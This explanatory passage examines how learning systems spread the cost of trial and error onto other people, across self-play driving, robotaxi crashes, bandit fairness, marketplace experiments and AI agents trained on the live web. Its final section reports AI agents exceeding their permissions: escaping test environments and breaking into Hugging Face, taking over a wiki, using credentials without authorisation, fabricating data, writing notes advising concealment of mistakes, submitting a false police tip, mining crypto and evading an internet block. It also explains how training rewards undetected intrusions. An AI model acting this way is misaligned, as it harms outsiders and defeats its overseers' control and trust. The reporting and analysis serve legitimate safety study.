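Most of the large experiments now use self-play, in which a learner practises against copies of itself. In the biggest one, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a single neural network to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in simulated towns with up to 150 road users each (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

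Each simulated road user earned reward for reaching random destinations and keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions, red lights, missed stop signs and harsh movements. The researchers weighted these rewards and penalties differently for each road user and hid its weights from the others. As a result, some drove cautiously, some jumped red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Because most driving is uneventful, the training software discarded up to 80 percent of the experience to focus training on moments when the choice of action mattered.

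A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the US rate, human drivers would kill about 11 people over that distance, and a beginner would do far worse. In one test, where several lanes had to merge into one, the simulated cars drove out of their lanes and crashed after the first 100 million steps. They merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, when they had covered about 90 million kilometres. The strongest reason for using a simulator is that no one could let a car make those mistakes among real people.

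The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers, or as little as 24,800 per crash in one study of San Francisco. The comparison favours the software because, for the long test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often and set every road user's weights to put safety first. The software therefore shared the road only with careful copies of itself, while human drivers share it with a mix of other drivers.

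The tests with other simulated traffic are more informative. On a benchmark built from recorded driving by the robotaxi company Waymo, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, simulated vehicles swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. Each scenario lasts 8 to 14 seconds, so together they amount to 98 to 171 hours of driving. That is enough to show that the policy copes with a wide range of situations, but far too little to estimate how often it would be involved in a fatal crash.

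On a second benchmark, nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In four of them, pedestrians walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them, because the simulated pedestrians don't react to anything. On a third benchmark, people and cyclists darting into the road accounted for 20 percent of recorded faults. The researchers say preventing these faults would mean tailoring the policy to the test. That may be true of the test, but RSS also leaves these people exposed. If both the distance rule and the simulator's scoring treat them as exceptions, a car could pass every check and still be bad at avoiding them.

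### What simulated road users leave out

Gigaflow models pedestrians as small, slow vehicles. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all the simulator's agents share the same model of motion and the same way of choosing destinations. A real pedestrian can turn on the spot, step backwards or stop to talk to somebody. *SHRED* instead trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians each with its own kind of movement, rewards and goals.

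Copies of one policy may also learn to rely on each other. Pushing into a gap can work in a simulator because the other cars have learned to make room, but a human driver may not make room. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach using other software, with the long-term aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies performed worse than Gigaflow's and in some respects drove differently from people.

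Adding human data is one remedy. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can be unpredictable and may fail to coordinate safely with people, so it rewards the learner for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested how much data is needed. With 100 training maps, half an hour of human driving reduced the collision rate in one test from 34.6 to 22.4 percent, while three hours reduced it slightly less, to 25.5 percent. More maps helped more than human data did. A policy trained on 50,000 maps without human data collided in 7.6 percent of cases, which is still a high rate.

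A deeper problem with any simulator is that it can be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of a particular policy. A new policy then does something strange once in 100 million times, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never did this, so nobody had found out whether the simulated drivers respond to it as people would. Learning makes the problem worse because its purpose is to find behaviour that the old policy didn't have.

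Developers can check how people respond to a new manoeuvre on a test track, or at low speed with volunteers, before they rely on a simulator's prediction, without going back to exploring on the road. How people respond is becoming a more practical question because companies have adopted self-play training. PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains its autonomous lorries this way.

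### Crashes and investigations

Driverless cars have a longer record on public roads. The cases below involve software that companies were testing or had deployed. None involved a car trying random actions in traffic to see what would happen, so they are better evidence about the faults of finished or nearly finished policies than about exploration.

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and lost track of her path each time. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a marked crossing.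 The safety driver, who was supposed to make up for such gaps, had been looking at a phone.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a sensible safety response to a minor collision, but the software could not reliably detect that somebody was underneath. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

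Waymo has by far the most evidence. In 2025 its own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated human crash rates in the same cities, and reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By August 2026 the company had driven more than 200 million driverless miles, according to Waymo (2026). This is good evidence about injuries, but it can't yet settle whether the death rate is below the human average, because even 200 million miles without a death would show that with only 89 percent confidence. The software has also changed many times over those miles.

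Crash counts need careful reading because federal records of Waymo crashes can include those in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo. In one report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

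Crash counts omit dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A road worker might reasonably regard a near miss there as harm.

Tesla's fleet is newer. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the vehicle. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened on driverless taxi trips at no more than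 about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in test runs with a test driver. We can't tell whether the cars are safer than human drivers without knowing how many miles they drove.

In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit near schools. The petitioner supplied three videos and no reports of crashes, so the allegation is worth checking, but the evidence for it is still weak.

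The regulator's latest inquiry into Waymo is the most relevant to learning. Waymo's cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

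As after the Tallinn crash, it was the company that was learning by trial and error. More cars passed stopped school buses, which was evidence that its change had not fully worked.

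## Online platforms and who bears the burden of experiments

Online platforms explore on the public much more openly than car makers do, because a dull video or a slow route rarely injures anybody. A single trial does very little harm, but a platform can run millions of them, and the harm doesn't fall evenly. Some of it falls on users, who may benefit later from what the platform learns. Some falls on sellers, creators and other customers who were not part of the test, and who are bystanders in much the same sense as the people who share a pavement with the delivery robot.

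### Early users pay for later ones

Most research on this subject uses the multi-armed bandit problem, a simpler model than the Markov decision process. Users arrive one at a time, and the system picks one option (called an "arm") for each user and sees only that option's result. Nothing carries over from one user to the next except what the system has learned.

Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. Five percent of readers click on one and 4 percent on the other, but the site doesn't know this at first. If it shows the worse headline to 1,000 visitors before settling on the better one, it loses about 10 clicks. This loss is called its regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start.

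Regret can also be worked out for one group of users, g:

R_g = E[ Σ (μ(a*_t) − μ(a_t)) ]

The sum covers only the users t who belong to the group. μ(a) is the average reward of option a, a_t is the option the system chose for user t, and a*_t is the best option available to that user. If 900 of the 1,000 visitors were using phones, phone users bore nine of the ten lost clicks.

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. The present user would prefer the option that looks best now, and only later users gain when the system tries something else on her. A greedy system, which always picks the option that looks best, would spare her this burden, but it can settle permanently on a bad option, like the delivery robot that never goes back to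 the shopfronts after one slow trip.

### Three groups and two bridges

More data will not always help everybody. Raghavan and colleagues constructed an example in which one group's data make another group worse off.

A navigation app sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of users, start at A and can reach only the top bridge. The remaining users are the minority, and 95 percent of them start at C and can reach only the bottom bridge. The other 5 percent of the minority start at B and can reach both bridges, so they are the only drivers whose route the app can choose.

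Suppose the app expects 100,000 drivers in all. About 95,000 start at A, 4,750 at C and 250 at B. Drivers arrive on time in 50 percent of trips over the better bridge and 49.7 percent over the other. The app chooses for B drivers by the same upper-confidence-bound rule that sent the delivery robot to the shopfronts. With this many users, the bonus added to a bridge's average result is about 6.8/√N, where N is the number of trips over it so far. After the first 10,000 drivers, the position is roughly this:

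| Who uses the app | Trips over top bridge | Trips over bottom bridge | Bonus for top | Bonus for bottom | Where B drivers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,500 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Bottom |
| The minority only | 25 | 475 | 1.36 | 0.31 | Top |

The bridges differ by only 0.003 in quality, so the bonus determines which one the app chooses. When everyone uses the app, the A drivers supply so much information about the top bridge that the app keeps sending B drivers over the bottom one to learn more about it. The A majority's presence therefore hurts the B minority if the top bridge is better and helps it if the bottom bridge is better.

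Raghavan and colleagues proved how these losses grow with the total number of users, T, when the gap between the bridges is 1/√T. If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a fixed limit when only the minority uses the app, but grows at least in proportion to √T when everyone does. If the bottom bridge is better, the two results swap.

No algorithm can always achieve the better of the two results. If the two bridges are equally likely to be the good one, the minority's expected regret grows at least in proportion to √T under any algorithm, including one that ignores the majority's data, because the app can't identify which case it is in. The bottom bridge carries at most about a twentieth of the traffic, so even after all T trips the random error in its average is about 2.2/√T, more than twice the gap the app needs to detect.

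The theorem is about how the harm grows, and the harm in the example is small. With 100,000 drivers, sending all 250 B drivers over the wrong bridge makes about 0.8 drivers late on average. With 10 million, it makes about eight of the 25,000 B drivers late. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the planned number of users grows. They show that if the gap stays fixed and the app runs for long enough, the majority's presence can only help. This is more reassuring for bridges than for a platform whose products change every week, which may never get past the early stage in which the harm occurs.

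Variety among users can also remove the problem. Raghavan and colleagues studied a greedy system that updates its estimates in batches. If the features of every option vary slightly at random from one user to the next, this system does nearly as well as any algorithm could, and the harm from the majority almost disappears. Users' ordinary choices then supply the information the system would otherwise have to get by experimenting. The bridge example lacks this variety, because an A driver can never provide information about the bottom bridge.

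None of these results covers the people who live beside the bottom bridge and get the extra traffic, because group regret counts only the people the system serves.

### Sharing the cost by bargaining

Someone usually has to try the bad options, and Baek and Farias asked how a system should divide that work. Suppose a lunch app adds a soup that both vegetarians and meat-eaters can eat. The app knows that vegetarians' best existing dish has an average score of 0.5 and meat-eaters' best has 0.7. The soup's average score is 0, but the app has to find this out.

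If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, a good learner needs about (2/Δ²) · ln T tastings to rule the soup out, where T is the number of users and Δ is how much worse the soup is than the group's best dish. With 22,000 users, ln T is about 10. A group of only vegetarians would need about 80 tastings and lose half a point each time. A group of only meat-eaters would lose 0.7 points each time but need only about 41 tastings, because the soup is easier to rule out against a better dish.

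When the groups share an app, 80 tastings are enough for both. The table gives the long-run results of three ways to divide them:

| Arrangement | Vegetarians' tastings | Meat-eaters' tastings | Vegetarians' regret | Meat-eaters' regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate apps | 80 | 41 | 40 | 29 | 69 |
| Shared app, lowest total regret | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Shared app, bargaining rule | 60 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 44 |

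A standard learner produces the second row without anyone intending it. The app offers a vegetarian the soup whenever its optimistic estimate for the soup rises above 0.5. Each tasting pushes the estimate back down, so it rarely reaches the 0.7 at which the app would offer the soup to a meat-eater. Baek and Farias proved that, for bandits of this type, under any policy that minimises total regret, the group whose best option is worst gains nothing from sharing the system with others. They call these policies "arbitrarily unfair".

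Their alternative comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. A group's gain is the regret it would have had on its own minus its regret in the shared system, and the policy maximises

Σ log(gain of group g)

over all the groups. The logarithm of a gain near zero is hugely negative, so the rule never leaves a group with nothing if it can avoid it. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. It wastes no gains, treats groups in identical positions identically, gives the same answer if somebody rescales one group's rewards, and doesn't change its choice when an option it would have rejected disappears.

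The condition about rescaling avoids the problem the considerate agent has when values are recorded on the wrong scale. The drawback is that the rule depends heavily on what each group could have achieved alone, and a group that would have done badly alone gets no extra help for that reason.

The algorithm follows these steps each time a user arrives:

1. It estimates every option's average reward from the data so far.
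2. It works out what share of the remaining trials of each bad option each group should bear under the bargaining rule.
3. If some option has the highest optimistic estimate for any group, and the user's group has done less than its share of trying it, the user gets that option.
4. Otherwise, the user gets the option that looks best for her.

In the soup example, the bargain raises total regret by about 10 percent in the long run. Baek and Farias simulated the same numbers with 3,000 users and found an increase of 4.7 percent. They also measured how much of the total gain from sharing is lost under the rule. In randomly generated problems, the typical loss was 7 percent with three groups and under 2 percent with fifty. In problems they designed to be lopsided, the loss was between 33 and 52 percent.

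Sometimes no bargain is necessary. For example, if the soup were the vegetarians' favourite dish, the app would learn about it from their ordinary orders, and meat-eaters would benefit without anyone being worse off.

The case study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. It uses records of about 5,700 patients to calculate how much regret a system would cause while learning to choose among low, medium and high doses. The figures below are for three racial groups, which the study doesn't name, and are scaled to remove the effect of the number of patients.

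| Regret while learning | First group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Bargaining rule | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

When total regret is minimized, the third group does nearly all the exploring and gains only 7.6 from the shared system. Under the bargaining rule it gains 24.6, and the total gain falls by less than 1 percent. Most of the third group's increase comes from a smaller gain for the second group. When Baek and Farias divided patients by age instead, the bargaining rule raised the gain for patients under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4 and reduced the total gain by 6 percent.

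This is good evidence that a system can spread the burden much more evenly with little loss in overall performance, but it is weaker evidence about medicine, because no patient received a dose from the system and the calculation assumes that the statistical model is exactly right. The reward also records only whether the dose was in the correct band, so a dose slightly too low counts the same as one that causes a dangerous bleed. To guard against such harms, a hospital would need to limit what the system may try on any patient before the system divides the remaining experiments among them.

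### Letting others do the exploring

The meat-eaters avoided the soup because of how the app worked. A person or company can also deliberately avoid exploring by watching what others do. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies how much such a free rider can benefit.

They first proved that a learner on its own can't avoid the losses from exploring. Any policy that learns reasonably well in every problem has to keep trying every option, with the number of tries growing with ln T, because a restaurant that has disappointed a diner several times might just have had bad nights. A lone learner's regret therefore keeps growing, but slowly, roughly doubling between 1,000 meals and a million.

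A free rider's regret, by contrast, can stay below a fixed limit forever. If another learner uses a standard upper-confidence-bound rule, the free rider can do this by choosing whatever that learner has chosen most often so far, without knowing how any of the learner's meals turned out. Jung and colleagues note that advertisers can already buy services that show where their competitors advertise and how well the adverts do.

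Copying works this well only if everyone wants the same thing. When tastes differ, the free rider needs to know both what the others are like and how satisfied they were. If she lacks either piece of information, her regret may grow with ln T again. For example, she can't learn much from a queue outside a chilli restaurant unless she knows whether the people in it like hot food.

Free riding is unfair to whoever explores, but it can be good for bystanders. If ten delivery firms each test the shopfront strip, pedestrians there have to put up with ten sets of trials, compared with one if nine of the firms copy the tenth. However, each firm may wait for another to go first, so nobody finds the better route. Firms could avoid both the unfairness and the waiting by sharing their results and the cost of getting them, though a firm that has paid for useful knowledge has a reason to keep it to itself.

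### When a test reaches people outside it

In the cases discussed so far, the burden falls on the people the system experiments on. In a marketplace, a test can also affect people who never received the treatment, because buyers compete for the same goods and sellers for the same buyers. Researchers call this spillover, or interference.

*Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems* (Blake and Coey, 2014) found that an email campaign at the auction site eBay affected buyers who weren't emailed, because they bid in the same auctions as those who were. Suppose 100 items will sell with or without the emails, and each group would normally win 50. If the emails lead the emailed buyers to win five more, the result is 55 to 45. The campaign then appears to have produced 10 extra sales when it produced none, and five people who weren't emailed have lost items they would have won.

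To avoid this problem, Blake and Coey compared whole auctions in which most bidders belonged to the same group. Such research suggests that a simple comparison of buyers can overstate a treatment's effect by up to 100 percent, according to Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*.

An experiment on some sellers can also take sales from others. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* describes an eBay test that advised some sellers to lower unrealistic prices. Buyers may move from sellers without the advice to sellers with it, so the treated group sells more but eBay's total sales don't rise. Wang's team therefore assigned the advice by type of product, across roughly 10,000 narrow categories, because someone shopping for a phone will switch to another phone seller but is unlikely to buy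 shoes instead.

The best measurement comes from a test that Holtz and colleagues ran on 2.6 million listings on the rental site Airbnb from 16 to 21 March 2019. Airbnb raised its guest fee for half of the listings and lowered it for the other half. The researchers had first clustered listings that the same guests tended to view. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee separately for each listing, so fees differed within a cluster. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

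The higher fee appeared to reduce a host's bookings by 0.345 when fees were assigned listing by listing, but by only 0.277 when they were assigned to clusters of listings. About 20 percent of the apparent effect (plus or minus 9 percentage points) was therefore due to interference, as guests who saw both fees side by side moved to the cheaper listing. The true share could be larger because clusters don't completely separate competing listings.

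Holtz and colleagues use a simple model that also gives an idea of who gained and lost:

Y = α + βZ + γρ

Y is a host's bookings, α is the bookings she would get if all fees were low, Z is 1 if her fee is high and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of her competitors with high fees. Taken at face value, the two estimates give β = −0.345 and β + γ = −0.277, so γ = 0.068. In a mixed neighbourhood, where ρ is one half, a host with the high fee loses 0.311 bookings and a host with the low fee gains 0.034. If every host has the high fee, each loses 0.277.

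Clustering made the measurement more accurate and, on these figures, slightly reduced the loss to each host with the higher fee. But clustered tests are less precise, so a company may have to run them for longer or on more people. Whether the spillover helps or harms other hosts also depends on the test. If Airbnb had left most fees alone and cut them for a few hosts, the hosts outside the test would have lost bookings.

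Airbnb hosts affected by changes to their competitors' fees would probably not have known the cause, since only 21 percent of hosts looked at even one competing listing in their area in the month before the test. The clearest bystanders were the newer listings, whose fees Airbnb didn't change while their competitors' fees went up or down. The main results cover only the listings in the test.

Spillovers seemed to be larger where there were many empty rooms per guest, accounting for 29 percent of the apparent effect, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. The difference could be chance, but it makes sense. When a guest chooses a cheaper listing, someone else books the room they passed over if the town is going to fill up anyway, but if half the rooms are empty, the host of that room loses the booking.

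Researchers study spillovers mostly because these effects make a company's estimates wrong, and only incidentally because they harm others. *Cross-unit spillovers in A/B testing* examines effects between advertisers and groups competitors into clusters. It has to assume that nothing spills between clusters, which it can't test directly. A company that wanted to protect outsiders would need to measure the effects on them separately and limit their losses as it would any other cost.

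### Job leads on LinkedIn

The stakes were higher in a series of experiments that Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported in 2022 in *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*. Over five years, the professional network LinkedIn tested different versions of the feature that suggests people a member may know on more than 20 million people. Some versions suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones.

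The researchers tested an old idea in sociology, that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different jobs. Moderately weak ties did lead to more job moves than strong ones, but the benefit shrank for the weakest ties. Weak ties helped most in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and strong ties did better in those that rely on it less.

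During the experiments, members formed about 2 billion new connections and started some 600,000 new jobs. These totals cover all members and do not measure the experiments' effect. Members whose version suggested less useful contacts were somewhat less likely to change jobs than they would have been with a better version. They could not have known this, and some critics objected that members had not meaningfully agreed to take part.

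The experiment may also have harmed people outside the comparison, because when a suggested contact helps one person get a job, another applicant may miss out on it. Comparing members who saw different versions can't show how often this happened, for the same reason that comparing emailed buyers with other buyers misled eBay. The study is strong evidence about which contacts help the person who has them, but it doesn't show whether better suggestions increase the total number of good matches between people and jobs or mainly change who gets the jobs.

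### New creators and their first viewers

Exploration can also help people whose interests the system doesn't usually take into account. A recommender that shows only videos that have already done well gives a new creator no chance to find an audience. Recommenders discover new creators by trying unfamiliar videos on viewers.

*After One-Click Video* (2026) describes the usual method. The platform shows a newcomer's video to a small group, perhaps 100 people who might like it. If the video does better than similar ones, it goes to about 500 people, then to more. If it fails at any stage, the platform stops showing it to larger groups.

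A trial this small is hard on the creator. Suppose 10 percent of viewers like a typical video and 12 percent would like hers. If her video needs more than 10 likes from its first 100 viewers to be shown more widely, it has a one-in-three chance of falling short. With 1,000 viewers and the same standard, that chance drops to about 3 percent, but the platform would have to show every newcomer's video, including the bad ones, to ten times as many people.

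A test that splits only the viewers can't measure how exploration benefits creators. If viewers in the exploration group discover a good video, the platform soon recommends it to the other group too, and the difference between the groups disappears. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this on a short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the viewers. For example, 5 percent of viewers would see only a random 5 percent of the videos, and another 5 percent of viewers would see only a different random 5 percent. The researchers often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group.

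In one group, the platform reserved some places for videos that were new or had small audiences. Once a video received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places. Su and colleagues counted only reactions after that point, so a video couldn't score well just because the platform had promoted it.

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Change in number of videos |
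|---|---|
| More than 100 within 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 within 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 within 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million within 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million within 3 months | +54% |

The increase was about 50 percent even among the biggest successes, so exploration wasn't just giving weak videos a brief audience. The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the group with reserved places made more videos that found an audience. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) also found, in a separate one-month test on a platform of similar size, that creators uploaded more when new videos had a reserved place.

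Viewers bear part of the burden. Su and colleagues say that recommending videos the system is less certain about often reduces how much people watch in the short term, although "Fresh Content Needs More Attention" found the effect to be minor. Established creators presumably lose out too, because they can't have the places reserved for newcomers. The published figures count videos that found an audience but leave out any that lost viewers as a result.

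Su and colleagues treat viewers' experience as a guardrail, meaning that it should stay roughly level while the number of successful videos rises. In effect, this limits viewers' average dissatisfaction. As with any limit on an average, a few people could still fare much worse, such as viewers whose interests are so unusual that most trial videos bore them.

One way to reduce that burden is to try new material on people who enjoy it. *PIE* (2023) describes a system that introduced viewers on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service, to creators they hadn't seen before. The system put exploratory videos in fixed positions, but the researchers suggest that a later version could vary how often each viewer sees them according to her preferences. Viewers who like novelty would then see more of them. That seems fairer than placing the burden on whichever group has the least to lose, provided that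 the system can distinguish viewers who enjoy exploratory videos from those who merely tolerate them.

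## AI agents trained with access to the internet

When a company trains an AI agent by trial and error on the live web, it chooses only the task, and the agent chooses the steps. The company therefore has less control than an online platform, which chooses the experiments it runs on its users. The people affected by the agent may never have heard of the company.

### Many attempts at one task

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when other software carries out commands in that text, such as a search or a request to a website, and returns the results to it. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the state is everything the model has read and written so far on the task. An action is its next token or, more loosely, its next command. The policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible actions.

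The software picks each token at random according to those probabilities, usually with the Boltzmann formula described earlier. Two attempts at the same task can therefore differ considerably, and this variation is how the model explores.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT-5.6 models by rewarding reasoning that led to successful output, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* (2026). It has revealed little about the details. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Leaving out some limits on the size of each change, it works like this:

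1. The model makes a group of separate attempts at one task.
2. A checker gives attempt i a reward r_i, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software calculates A_i = (r_i − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
4. It makes every token in attempts with a positive A_i more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts to find a county's average earnings succeed. Each success gets an A of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If one successful attempt read a published table and the other entered part of a website without permission, both get 2.65. As with the pedestrian, harm to the website's owner affects the reward only if a designer includes it. The method also reinforces whole attempts, so an agent that intrudes on a site, finds nothing useful and then gets the answer from the published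 table will become more likely to intrude next time.

Training can make a rare intrusion common. Suppose the permitted way of doing a task works 10 percent of the time and an intrusive way works 80 percent of the time, but the model tries the intrusive way in only one of 1,000 attempts. In an idealised version of the training update, each round multiplies the odds of intruding by e^{η(0.8 − 0.1)}, where η sets the size of the change. With η at 0.1, the odds rise by about 7 percent a round, and after 99 rounds the model intrudes in half of its attempts. With 1,000 attempts per round, it will have intruded nearly 10,000 times by then.

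The developer could subtract 1 point for every intrusion it detects, but in this example the penalty reverses the trend only if the developer detects more than 70 percent of intrusions. At lower detection rates, training rewards undetected intrusions.

### What happened to outsiders in 2026

When an agent practises on live websites, the bystanders are the people who own the sites, use them or have personal data on them. Reading a public page rarely hurts anyone, but several incidents in 2026, at different stages of development, involved more than reading.

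OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, judged an incident during testing to be the most severe. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack the same month. It stopped some training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI didn't name the other four services, so outsiders can't check what happened to them or when they found out.

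OpenAI was slower to disclose another case. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported in September that a large group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models…* (2026) attributes episodes of this kind to models pursuing training tasks. The known damage is the misuse of the site itself. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had regarded the activity as another instance of misalignment, in which agents pursue goals nobody intended, and had already documented the problem in its own coding agents. That may be a sensible category for a developer, but it makes little difference to whoever runs the wiki whether the misuse counts as a security incident or a research finding.

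After the criticism, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still decide what to leave out. Two of the six cases arose in training and involved no outsiders. They were notes that models wrote to themselves, including advice to hide mistakes. In another case, agents told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites. In a fourth, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used somebody's login details without authorisation, failed to find the figures and made them up. Forlini reports no confirmed damage from these last two cases, and doesn't say at what stage of development they occurred or whether OpenAI told the owners.

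### US government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and with data from the Census Bureau. The incidents occurred in the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The agents read public information. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC login details, seen anything confidential or changed any data, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026).

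Altman said the company's review covered internet use "during training and evaluation", but did not say which of the two had led to these visits. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations as it identified possible effects on their systems. It did not say when it notified each agency, so some may have waited months to be told.

Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce reported further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

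The confirmed damage to government sites is therefore slight. That is reassuring about these visits, but much less so about the company's ability to track its agents, since an outside lab alerted it to some of their activity. Even a failed attack makes work for other people. Somebody at the department had to check the systems, and the agent's reward probably doesn't account for that person's time.

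### Other developers

Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Nach Hacks*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic's staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

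In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, some on US government websites. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) links that disclosure to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. In one case from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so the confirmed damage was small, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026).

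ROME, an agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training and set off internal security alarms, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Axios names no outside victim. The team tightened restrictions, changed the training, and disclosed the incident in a research paper.

These cases are weak evidence about how often exploration harms outsiders. Several arose in tests, where the policy may have been fixed, and nobody has published the number of attempts that caused no harm. The cases do show that an agent's actions during training or testing can affect people who have no connection to the task, and who may not find out until weeks or months later.

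### The September pause

OpenAI had added safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but its most capable models still found gaps in them. In a test in September, a model that should have had no internet access got answers from an outside chatbot, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The chatbot's operator is the only affected outsider mentioned in the published accounts. They report no damage and don't say whether or when OpenAI told the operator.

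The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed training eleven days later, on 1 October. Reports disagree about when the pause began. IANS dates the incident to 2 September, while KQED says the company decided to pause a few hours after the disclosure of 25 September. Ammon News gives 20 September, which best fits an eleven-day pause ending on 1 October, so the public probably heard about it on the 25th.

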